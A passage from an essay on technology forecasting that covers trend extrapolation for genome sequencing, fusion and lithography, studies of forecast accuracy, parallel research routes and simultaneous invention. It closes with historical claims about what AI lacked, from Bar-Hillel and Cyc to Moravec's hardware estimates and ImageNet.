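| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% | 2028 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | 82% | End of 2012 |
| April 2015 | $4,200 | 16% | 2023 |
| August 2019 | $940 | 29% | Reached |

In October 2007 the gap was ln(7,100), or about 8.9, and it had narrowed by an average of 0.43 a year over the previous six years. Dividing the gap by that rate gives an estimate of nearly 21 years to close it. By the institute's figures, the cost fell below $1,000 in 2019, less than 12 years later. The sequencing company Illumina had announced a $1,000 genome in January 2014, but only for customers who bought ten of its machines for about $10 million.

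The extrapolation failed because laboratories changed methods. Until 2007 the large centres used Sanger sequencing, which copies DNA into fragments of different lengths and sorts them in thin tubes, typically 96 at a time. The machines that replaced it read millions of fragments at once on a surface. In the four years after the centres switched at the start of 2008, costs fell by a factor of about 900, compared with about 5.5 had they continued at the old pace.

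The forecast still fails when noise is added. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.34 for a technology that improves as fast as sequencing did from 2001 to 2007. At that volatility, and even allowing for uncertainty about the trend, the fall between 2007 and 2011 was nearly six standard deviations larger than a plain random walk predicts, so shocks of the usual size could not plausibly have produced it. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which include the years after the switch, DNA sequencing has both the fastest trend of the 53 technologies and the highest volatility.

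The new methods were already on sale in 2007. The company 454 Life Sciences had been selling a machine of this type since 2005, and Solexa, which Illumina later bought, had followed in 2006. The cost series did not include these methods because the big centres had not yet adopted them. A trend reflects the methods in use, so it may not show a replacement already on sale.

In 2004 the institute had begun funding new sequencing methods, aiming for a $100,000 genome in five years and a $1,000 genome in ten. By its own figures, the cost fell below $100,000 in 2009, on schedule, and below $1,000 five years late. These targets were much more accurate than the extrapolation made three years later with more data. But a target is not quite a forecast, since the institute was paying people to meet it, and funders have set many targets that nobody met.

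Extrapolating the trend could also give a date that was too early. A forecaster in October 2011 who relied on the previous four years would have expected the $1,000 genome at the end of 2012, more than six years before it arrived. Laboratories had already made most of the gains from switching, and costs fell by less than half over the next three and a half years.

The $1,000 threshold was partly an arbitrary round number. The institute's figures leave out most of the cost of interpreting a genome, and medicine did not change sharply when the cost fell from $1,100 to $900.

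### Fusion

In 1955, the British engineer John Lawson worked out roughly how long a fusion reactor has to keep its fuel hot and dense. The easiest reaction combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron escapes with about four-fifths of the energy. The helium nucleus stays in the plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas where the reaction takes place, and heats it. The plasma ignites when this heating alone makes up for the heat it loses.

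The threshold follows from comparing the two. Take an equal mixture with n nuclei per cubic metre at temperature T, measured in units of energy. The helium heats each cubic metre at a rate of ¼n²⟨σv⟩E, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma holds 3nT of heat per cubic metre, counting both nuclei and electrons. If it loses this heat over a confinement time τ, the rate of loss is 3nT/τ. Setting the heating at least equal to the loss and rearranging gives

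nTτ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩E)

The left side is called the triple product. The right side is smallest at about 160 million degrees Celsius, where it is roughly 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. At a typical density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the plasma would have to hold its heat for about two seconds.

From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the best triple product in tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine plasma with magnetic fields, doubled roughly every 1.8 years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled slightly more slowly. In the second half of the 1990s, Japan's JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10²¹, half of what ignition requires. At that rate of doubling, ignition would have been less than two years away, but no magnetic machine had reached it by 2025.

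Much of the earlier progress had come from building larger machines, which hold their heat for longer. The next step was ITER, an international tokamak with about twice the radius of the largest existing ones. Governments first proposed it in 1985 and signed the agreement to build it in 2006, when they expected it to start up in 2016. In 2024 the project delayed the start of research to 2034 and the use of deuterium and tritium to 2039. The triple product had improved as fast as governments paid for new machines, so the trend stopped when new machines stopped arriving. No one could have predicted this from the curve up to 1997, but they could have from the state of ITER's funding.

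Lasers reached ignition first, at the National Ignition Facility in California. The facility squeezes a small capsule of fuel with 192 laser beams, and the fuel burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. When the facility opened in 2009, its managers aimed for ignition by 2012. They achieved it a decade late, on 5 December 2022, when the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules.

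Even shortly before this success, the trend pointed to the wrong date. The facility's best yield rose from about 0.05 megajoules in 2018 to 0.17 in the spring of 2021, a pace that would have put ignition around 2027. That August, a single shot produced 1.3 megajoules. Near ignition, extra heating from helium makes the fuel react faster and produce more helium, so a small improvement in the laser or the capsule can cause a huge increase in yield. With this kind of feedback, the trend in a system's output can make a component look much further from its threshold than it is.

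But a power station needs much more than ignition, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity. The laser took about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05 megajoules of light, so the ignition shot returned about 1% of the energy used. By April 2025 the facility had released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about four. A laser power station would need a gain of perhaps fifty or more, several times a second, but the facility fires about once a day. In magnetic fusion, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company near Boston, has been building a compact tokamak called SPARC with stronger magnets, and in 2025 the company planned to start it in 2027.

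### How often long-range forecasts come true

Genomes and fusion are memorable partly because the forecasts about them were so wrong. Researchers who check whole lists of old forecasts are less selective, but the hit rates they find range from 14% to 76%, largely because they define a hit differently.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a fairly strict rule: a forecast was right only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, unless the forecaster had given an explicit range. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins's team could check, all made at least ten years ahead, 152 were right (35%). Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 were right (37%).

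Of the methods, numerical trends produced the most accurate forecasts, with 38 of 80 right, compared with 10 of 61 for expert opinion. But the subject of the forecasts may well have mattered more than the method, and the two are hard to separate in these data. Almost all the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. The numerical ones come from three documents, whose success rates were 68% for a NASA report on space, 42% for a UN report on city populations and 20% for one on agriculture.

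Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for exactly ten years, partly because the 30% rule gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window. But *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper by the same group, used the same rule and found that accuracy fell from about 38% for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 14% for longer ones. It concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

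*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the source of the high figure of 76%. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists graded each statement from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A technology counted if somebody had a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental version in use by 2020. One that arrived in 2005 scored as well as one that arrived in 2019, so the average is little evidence that the forecasts got dates right. Because the study was published in 2018, the experts also had to judge some technologies before the deadline.

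Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Weapons aimed at visible targets were the lowest category, at 0.50. In that category, some forecasters predicted laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while another predicted that neither would be available.

A similar split appears in older forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. Albright suggested that steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in those fields in 1967. This is some of the better evidence that an improving trend is a useful sign, though it comes from one list and one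 unusually regular industry. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from that period had come true or were coming true, and that specialists in the relevant field did no better than other people.

These rates are hard to judge without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Mullins's team found a 1964 prediction that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although they had carried bazookas since 1942. A review on the blog Cold Takes of predictions by writers including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke found no clear numerical standard for a good record, so it relied on judgement.

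None of these studies shows how well people forecast components in particular. Kott and Perconti come closest, but when a source wrote that a technology would be possible if research on something else made enough progress, they shortened this to a statement that the technology would be available. The condition they deleted was often the missing component. They also treated each statement as being about a complete system or something it could do. A forecaster who correctly named the obstacle but was too hopeful about removing it would therefore have scored zero.

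Kott and Perconti also didn't count technologies that arrived but that nobody had forecast, an omission they regard as a serious limitation. Even if every forecast came true, the forecasts could still have missed most of the important technologies.

### Right about what, wrong about when

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often right about what will happen and nearly always wrong about when. His main example is the MIT Media Lab, whose projects Stewart Brand described in a 1988 book. Its researchers expected much of what became ordinary over the next three decades, including pocket computers and fast networks, but few of them got rich from it. Gwern blames bottlenecks whose timing is too hard to predict. Companies that start before the bottleneck clears fail, while those that wait for proof lose to a competitor that has already succeeded.

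He also quotes Eric Jackson, who expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was repeatedly disappointed before they suddenly did. Jackson said in 2013, "We can draw lines on a graph but we don't know the constraints."

The examples support the claim about timing better than the claim about foresight. Gwern chose the Media Lab because its predictions look good today, and a prediction without a deadline can never be proven wrong. The hit rates above suggest that dates are hard to predict, since most of Mullins's forecasts missed even a generous window. But Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, found that events came early about as often as late, so adding a few years to every forecast wouldn't help.

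Gwern's standard is also stricter than forecasting components requires. A start-up can fail by being two years early, but a government deciding whether to train more engineers can tolerate an error of five years. A company's success depends on customers, rivals and luck as well as on whether its components are good enough. Pets.com collapsed, though selling pet food online later became a business worth billions.

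Virtual reality shows how different the two dates can be. People had imagined it by the 1950s, and companies tried and failed to sell it for decades. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, later said that someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in mid-2008, but nobody was paying attention. An inventor's recollection is weak evidence, but if Luckey's is accurate, tracking the price of the parts would have given a better date than the record of failed headsets.

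## Several independent routes as a sign of arrival

The cost trend for genome sequencing showed no sign of the machines that would soon transform it, because the figures covered only the method the large centres were already using. A forecaster can also count the different approaches that might supply a component. If one fails, another may succeed, so a component with several possible approaches should be more likely to arrive than a component with only one.

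### The arithmetic of parallel routes

Suppose each of n routes has a probability p of succeeding by some date, and that the failure of one has no bearing on the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four independent routes to a component each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The component will therefore probably arrive, even though any given route will probably fail.

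This depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose all four need the same new material, which has a 50% chance of becoming available, and each would then have a 40% chance. Each route's overall chance is still 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, but the chance of at least one success is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 44%

Adding more routes that all need the material hardly helps. Their total can never exceed 50%, whereas ten independent routes would raise it to 89%.

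When routes share a dependency, the failure of one also lowers the chance that the others will succeed. If three of the four independent routes fail, the fourth still has a 20% chance. If they all need the same material, three failures are evidence that the material isn't available, and the fourth route's chance drops to about 7%. A quick test of independence is to ask how much bad news about one route would lower one's estimate for the others.

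A more laborious test of independence is to list everything each route needs, including materials, instruments, money and skilled people, cross off what already exists, and see which missing items appear on several lists. Earlier failures are also evidence, since attempts that failed for different reasons are more likely to be independent than attempts that all stopped at the same point. Inventors have proposed perpetual-motion machines using wheels, magnets and water, and all failed because they had to get energy from nothing. The same check is needed when counting proposed methods for continual learning in AI.

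Routes can also compete for money. If a budget would give one route a 40% chance of success, but splitting it four ways would give each only 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34%.

### Why a field might pursue many routes

The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written for the RAND Corporation, that the case for funding several approaches at once is strongest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Early work on several designs then provides information before anyone has to pay for the full system. Nelson developed the argument in a 1961 paper, though he warned that his model was too crude to give reliable numbers.

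Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to work. A field may therefore have many routes because success would be valuable and each route is unlikely to work, which makes the number of routes a weaker sign of arrival. The nth independent route adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the chance of success, where p is each route's chance of working. If success is worth 20 times the cost of one route, it pays to start seven routes that have a 20% chance each, but only four that have a 50% chance each. The seven routes have a 79% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 94% for the four.

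It also matters which routes people add. Other laboratories were purifying ordinary glass for optical fibre when Robert Maurer chose silica. His choice probably raised the overall chance of success more than another laboratory doing the same as the others would have.

### Simultaneous invention

People have often made the same discovery separately. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus, the telephone and the discovery of Neptune. Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger hypothesis from 1961, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples,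 so the ones made only once need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again.

Ogburn and Thomas used a loose standard for multiple inventions. They listed the flying machine as one, claimed by the Wrights and by Langley, even though Langley's full-sized aircraft fell into the Potomac. They also included Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he presented in 1865 and others repeated in 1900. That 35-year gap weakens the case that the discovery was inevitable.

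Merton's stronger hypothesis is difficult to test. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton thought even discoveries made only once would have been made by others if the first discoverer had not published. On this view, somebody else would have described natural selection if Darwin had not. That is convincing because Alfred Russel Wallace very nearly described it first, but most discoveries had no such second discoverer, and we can't observe whether someone else would have made them.

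*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) provides more systematic evidence, from an analysis of more than 40 million journal articles. It counts papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displaced the same older paper, so that later authors cited them instead. It concludes that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples. But two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same discovery, so this measure probably includes some pairs that a historian would reject.

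Li and colleagues also found more discoveries made independently by many people than Merton's Poisson model predicts. In that model, discoveries occur at random around a fixed average rate. If the average were one discoverer per discovery, five or more would turn up only about once in 270 cases. One natural explanation is that the rate jumps when a shared prerequisite arrives.

In the four-route example, if the routes are independent and at least one succeeds, there is a 31% chance that two or more do. If they share a prerequisite, the chance is 60%. A shared prerequisite makes it less likely that at least one route succeeds, but if one does, others are more likely to succeed too. Simultaneous inventions are therefore a reason to suspect that the inventors had all been waiting for the same thing, as the groups working towards the maser had been waiting for microwave equipment.

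Once several people have independently made the same invention, it is too late to forecast the arrival of its missing component. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other, and Louis Cailletet and Raoul Pictet liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877. An observer would have had warning only by spotting the prerequisite as it arrived or by knowing about the unfinished attempts. Lists of inventions made independently by several people also leave out problems that many people worked on separately and nobody solved.

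Unfinished attempts are sometimes visible. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that researchers often know both the problem and the possible ways of attacking it. This is less true in industry, where firms keep some of their knowledge secret. But the semiconductor industry published lists of the routes it was considering, which makes it an unusually good place to test the idea.

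### The chip industry's red cells

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. To fit more transistors on a chip, they need to print finer lines. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) listed what they would need over the following 15 years. According to its lithography chapter, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2001 Edition, Lithography* (2001), engineers needed to control the width of a processor's transistor gates to within 5.3 nanometres in 2001 and 0.7 nanometres by 2016. The tables used white for needs that manufacturers could already meet, yellow for those with a known solution, and red for those labelled "Manufacturable Solutions are NOT Known".

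A red cell is an unusually explicit record of a missing component. It lists a function, a threshold and the date by which the industry needs the component, and shows that nobody has a route to it. The date does not predict when the component will arrive.

Forecasters had been wrong about lithography for a long time by then. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes how experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. Their reasoning began with the formula for the finest line a machine can print:

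resolution = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the optics and the resist. A bigger lens prints finer lines, but the depth over which the image stays sharp, k₂ × wavelength / NA², shrinks faster than the line width. Manufacturers wanted this depth to be at least three times the resolution. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.5, that limits NA to about 0.167. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be about 240 nanometres, so the finest possible line would be about 1,400 nanometres.

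Physics set only part of that limit. Lens makers learned to build much larger lenses, chipmakers learned to work with a shallower image, and better resists helped bring k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the supposed limit had fallen to about 0.2 microns, and experts wrongly expected other methods to replace optical lithography within three or four years. IBM alone had meanwhile spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

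### Rival successors and a layer of water

The 2001 ITRS projected that optical lithography would last through the generation of chips with 65-nanometre features, due in 2007, but not the 45-nanometre generation, due in 2010. It listed several possible successors. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes what stopped most of them.

| Route | Main obstacles | What happened |
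|---|---|---|
| X-ray proximity | Masks | IBM and NTT gave up; Canon stopped in 2001 |
| Electron projection | Too few wafers per hour; heat distorted the masks | ASML left in 2001 and Nikon in 2005 |
| Ion projection | Costly ion sources; too few wafers per hour | Never became economical |
| 157 nm light | Lens material, resists, mask protection | Lost out to 193 nm immersion |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | Light source, mirrors, masks | First products in 2019 |

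These routes were less independent than they seem. Electron and ion projection both printed slowly because of limits on the beam current. Every route needed its own printing machine, masks, resists and measuring equipment, and none of the non-optical ones could use a pellicle, the thin film that keeps dust off a mask. Factories would also need resist filters with pores smaller than 50 nanometres, which did not exist. The ITRS warned that the industry couldn't afford to develop everything for several technologies, so progress on one was likely to take money from the others.

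Immersion lithography, the route that won, was not on the 2001 list. It puts a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The industry was already moving to light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at that wavelength, so the wavelength shortens to 134 nanometres in the water. That is shorter than the 157-nanometre light the industry planned to use next, and immersion required no new light source. According to ASML's *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, the 157-nanometre project ran into unexpected physical problems as the first machine came together.

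Two years later, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2003 Edition, Lithography* (2003) included immersion for both the 65- and 45-nanometre generations and postponed the end of optical lithography to 32 nanometres. In January 2004, industry leaders met in Los Angeles to compare seven contenders. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing* (2004) reports that they chose 193-nanometre immersion for features below 60 nanometres, a choice it calls conservative because factories would have to change little.

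Immersion was the least independent candidate because it used much of the same equipment as the existing method, but that equipment already worked. A route that relies heavily on proven parts may be more likely to succeed than one that needs a new light source, new masks and new mirrors, even if the second looks more original. A test of independence should therefore count only the *missing* items that routes share.

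Anyone who predicted from the 2001 list that chipmakers would find some way to print 45-nanometre features was right, but partly for the wrong reason, since none of the listed successors was used to print them. The list was still useful evidence of how much money and effort the industry was willing to spend.

### The thirty-year arrival of extreme ultraviolet

EUV lithography began when a prerequisite arrived, in the form of mirrors made of many thin layers. Most materials absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so lenses are useless, and earlier X-ray mirrors worked only at glancing angles. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* recounts how Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, read about the new mirrors and realised that they could focus this light. He presented the first images in 1986 to a sceptical audience. That same year, researchers at Bell Labs proposed a related scheme to the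 US government and got an extremely negative review. Two groups took up the idea at about the same time, as Merton would have expected, but products made with it didn't go on sale until 33 years later.

In 1997 an industry task force comparing the successors ranked EUV fourth, behind X-ray proximity, electron projection and ion projection. The companies and laboratories developing EUV expected production machines in the mid-2000s. By 2005 hard problems remained, above all the light source, and a keynote speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." The success of immersion had also made EUV less urgent. *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2012) still described the industry as undecided between EUV, maskless lithography and immersion with multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several passes.

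ASML shipped its first production EUV system in 2013, after Intel, Samsung and TSMC had agreed to put billions of dollars into the company. The machine makes its light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and by 2023 each machine cost about $350 million. EUV had been on the roadmaps since 2001, and IRDS (2020), the successor to the ITRS, reported that it was in high-volume use. CXRO's *EUV Lithography Science* notes that chipmakers now use EUV for their most advanced chips.

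The task force's ranking was therefore a poor guide to which route would last, and the developers' dates were more than a decade too early. Existing machines can also print a 7-nanometre chip without EUV, but VerWey cites an ASML estimate that this takes 34 lithography steps, compared with nine using EUV. Much of EUV's eventual benefit was that it was a cheaper and simpler way to do what the older route could still do.

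### Blue light from the less favoured crystal

For decades engineers could make red and green light-emitting diodes (LEDs), but not the bright blue ones they needed for full-colour displays and efficient white lamps. An LED produces light when electrons drop across an energy gap in a semiconductor, and the size of the gap sets the colour. The wavelength in nanometres is about 1,240 divided by the gap in electronvolts, so blue light at 450 nanometres needs a gap of about 2.8 electronvolts. An LED also needs an n-type layer, which supplies electrons, and a p-type layer, which supplies the vacancies they fall into.

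Blue LEDs had three main candidate materials. Silicon carbide LEDs were on sale by about 1990, but their crystal structure made them very inefficient. Zinc selenide had a band gap of about 2.7 electronvolts, close to what blue required, and its atomic spacing almost matched that of gallium arsenide, a crystal manufacturers could already buy, so they could grow zinc selenide on it with few defects. No available crystal matched gallium nitride this closely. Researchers grew it on sapphire, whose spacing differs by about 16%, and the resulting crystals contained hundreds of millions of defects or more per square centimetre. Experience with other semiconductors suggested that so many defects would ruin an LED. Nobody had made p-type gallium nitride either, and the American company RCA had abandoned the material in the 1970s.

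Most laboratories therefore chose zinc selenide, a sensible choice given what they knew. In 1991 a group at 3M used it to make the first blue-green semiconductor laser. Shuji Nakamura, an engineer at the small Japanese company Nichia, recalled in his 2014 Nobel lecture that about 500 people attended the zinc selenide sessions at a 1992 conference in Japan, while fewer than ten came for gallium nitride. His account fits the state of the two materials at the time, though winners may exaggerate how isolated they were.

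Researchers removed the main obstacles to blue gallium nitride LEDs between 1986 and 1993. In 1986 Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano at Nagoya University grew much better crystals by first covering the sapphire with a thin layer of aluminium nitride. In 1989 they made p-type gallium nitride by adding magnesium and treating the crystal with an electron beam. Shuji Nakamura at Nichia later found that heating the crystal also worked, and that hydrogen trapped in it had been disabling the magnesium. In late 1993 Nichia announced a blue LED about a hundred times as bright as the silicon carbide ones.

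Zinc selenide failed because its lasers never lasted more than a few hundred hours. Defects spread through the soft crystal as current flowed. Gallium nitride's defects had put most researchers off, but they mattered much less than expected because the material kept emitting light in spite of them.

The three materials had different weaknesses, so they were fairly independent routes. A forecaster who counted them in 1991 would have been right to expect a bright blue LED. But the count wouldn't have drawn much attention to gallium nitride, the material that worked. If zinc selenide had a 50% chance of success and gallium nitride had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed was 55%. Leaving out gallium nitride would lower the forecast by only five percentage points.

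## What AI researchers have said was missing

Anyone waiting for a bright blue LED in 1991 would have recognised one when it arrived. AI researchers have had a similarly clear standard for some goals, such as translation, but not for AGI. They have been saying what AI lacks since at least 1960, and some of those claims are old enough to check against later developments.

### A toy box and a playpen

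By his own account, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person working more than half-time on machine translation in June 1952. By the end of 1958, the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers, and many thought a working system was close. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel argued that they were wrong. In his example, a boy finds his lost toy box, and the next sentence reads "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that this means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but computers had no knowledge of how big pens and boxes are.

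The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already understand the world. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

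Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody should give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He thought this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

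He also explained why his colleagues overestimated their progress. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. Eliminating more than 99% of the renderings makes the work look almost finished, but the remaining words are the hardest. On a logarithmic scale, going from, say, 30,000 renderings to 81 is only 57% of the way to one.

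Bar-Hillel was right that the missing component had to supply knowledge of the world. Large language models do very well on tasks that require such knowledge, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), though the models mostly hold it implicitly rather than as a list of facts. He also had a usable threshold for machine translation, the work of an average qualified translator, which cost one to three cents a word in the late 1950s.

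Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was wrong that no machine could ever have the knowledge of the world that good translation requires, and half right about how machines would get it. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey in which he made this argument, warns against expecting much from statistics about language. Language models eventually got their knowledge of the world by learning statistical patterns in enormous amounts of text. But the survey also says that machines that cannot learn will never translate well consistently.

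In an early reply, Masterman (1959), who had seen Bar-Hillel's paper before it was published, disputed his argument and contended that fully automatic translation could be "reasonably idiomatic". That is a lower standard than Bar-Hillel's "high quality", so both could have been right.

### A million axioms by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build Cyc, a database of common sense that people would write by hand. This was roughly what Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that machine learning and language understanding had both failed to scale up because programs lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. Expert systems, the rule-based programs then in fashion, had a related problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that human experts often could not put their knowledge into words, and that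 turning what they did say into formal rules was slow and expensive.

Lenat argues in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995) that a program needs common sense to understand text but can't easily get it from text, because authors leave out what every reader knows. Hardly any book mentions, for example, that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat therefore planned to write roughly a million axioms by hand, after which Cyc would start learning the rest by reading in the mid-1990s.

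Lenat's forecast was unusually complete, with a function, a threshold, a route and a date. He met the threshold on time. By 1995 Cyc had about a million axioms, after roughly 100 person-years of work, but the rapid learning did not follow. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project eventually produced about 30 million assertions, using $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and says the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

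A million axioms was a much weaker threshold than 20 decibels per kilometre. Lenat called the exact number a red herring. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that two occupations are normally separate unless one is a kind of the other replaced about a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons." A better-organised database can therefore hold more knowledge in fewer axioms. The figure seems to have been a guess at how much knowledge Cyc would need to start learning, and nobody could test it without building most of the system.

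AI did need common sense, but people didn't have to code it by hand. Lenat was right that text rarely states common sense, but he underestimated how much of it a program could infer from text. A novel may never mention that hearts are hidden from view, but its characters behave as if they are. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* argues that the lack of a large, explicit store of common sense still holds back practical applications. That may be true where people need to inspect what a system knows, but a program doesn't need such a store to work out whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen.

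### Enough computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought AI mainly lacked computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he complained that his colleagues had "swept under the rug" the possibility that their machines were far too weak, partly because they feared losing funding.

Moravec worked out a threshold from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. As *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) explains, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

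10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. An earlier estimate, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled by the number of neurons instead of size and came to 10¹³. Moravec extended the trend in computing costs and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach the lower figure by about 2020 or 2030.

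The hardware came early. In 2017 Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card, could do about 11 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though these are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with Moravec from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well. McCarthy described a billion as a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary, so Moravec must have wanted about a million times the power of 1976 computers. AI researchers' computers then ran about a million instructions a second, so Moravec's threshold was about 10¹² instructions a second.

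Moravec's threshold therefore rose a hundredfold between 1976 and 1998. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, a hundredfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by only ten years, so even a rough threshold can give a useful date.

Moravec correctly identified computing power as a component AI needed, decades before enough of it was available. But McCarthy was right that it wasn't sufficient, since nobody could have turned a 2017 graphics card into a human-level AI with the ideas of 1976. Moravec also estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. A machine doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would do about 6 × 10²² in twenty years, and developers have used at least a hundred times as many to train a leading language model.

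### Labelled pictures and Hinton's diagnosis

In the mid-2000s most computer-vision researchers were trying to improve their algorithms, which they tested on fairly small collections of pictures. Fei-Fei Li thought the field needed far more data. In 2009 her group introduced ImageNet, which then contained 3.2 million pictures that people had sorted into 5,247 categories. Three years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. In the project's annual contest, the network's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

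Li's group had therefore named the component in advance, but it had not estimated how many pictures a program would need. It based its target on the size of WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and aimed for 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of the 80,000 noun concepts there. The winning network used only a thousand categories. In its 2009 paper, the group tested the data on simpler classifiers, not neural networks.

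Language models later made most of the labelling unnecessary, because they learn by predicting the next word, which is already in the text. They still needed huge amounts of data.

Hinton helped popularise backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in 1986. In lectures in the 2010s, he gave four reasons why it had disappointed people for so long. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and the computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers had also chosen poor starting values for the connection strengths and used the wrong function to turn each unit's input into its output.

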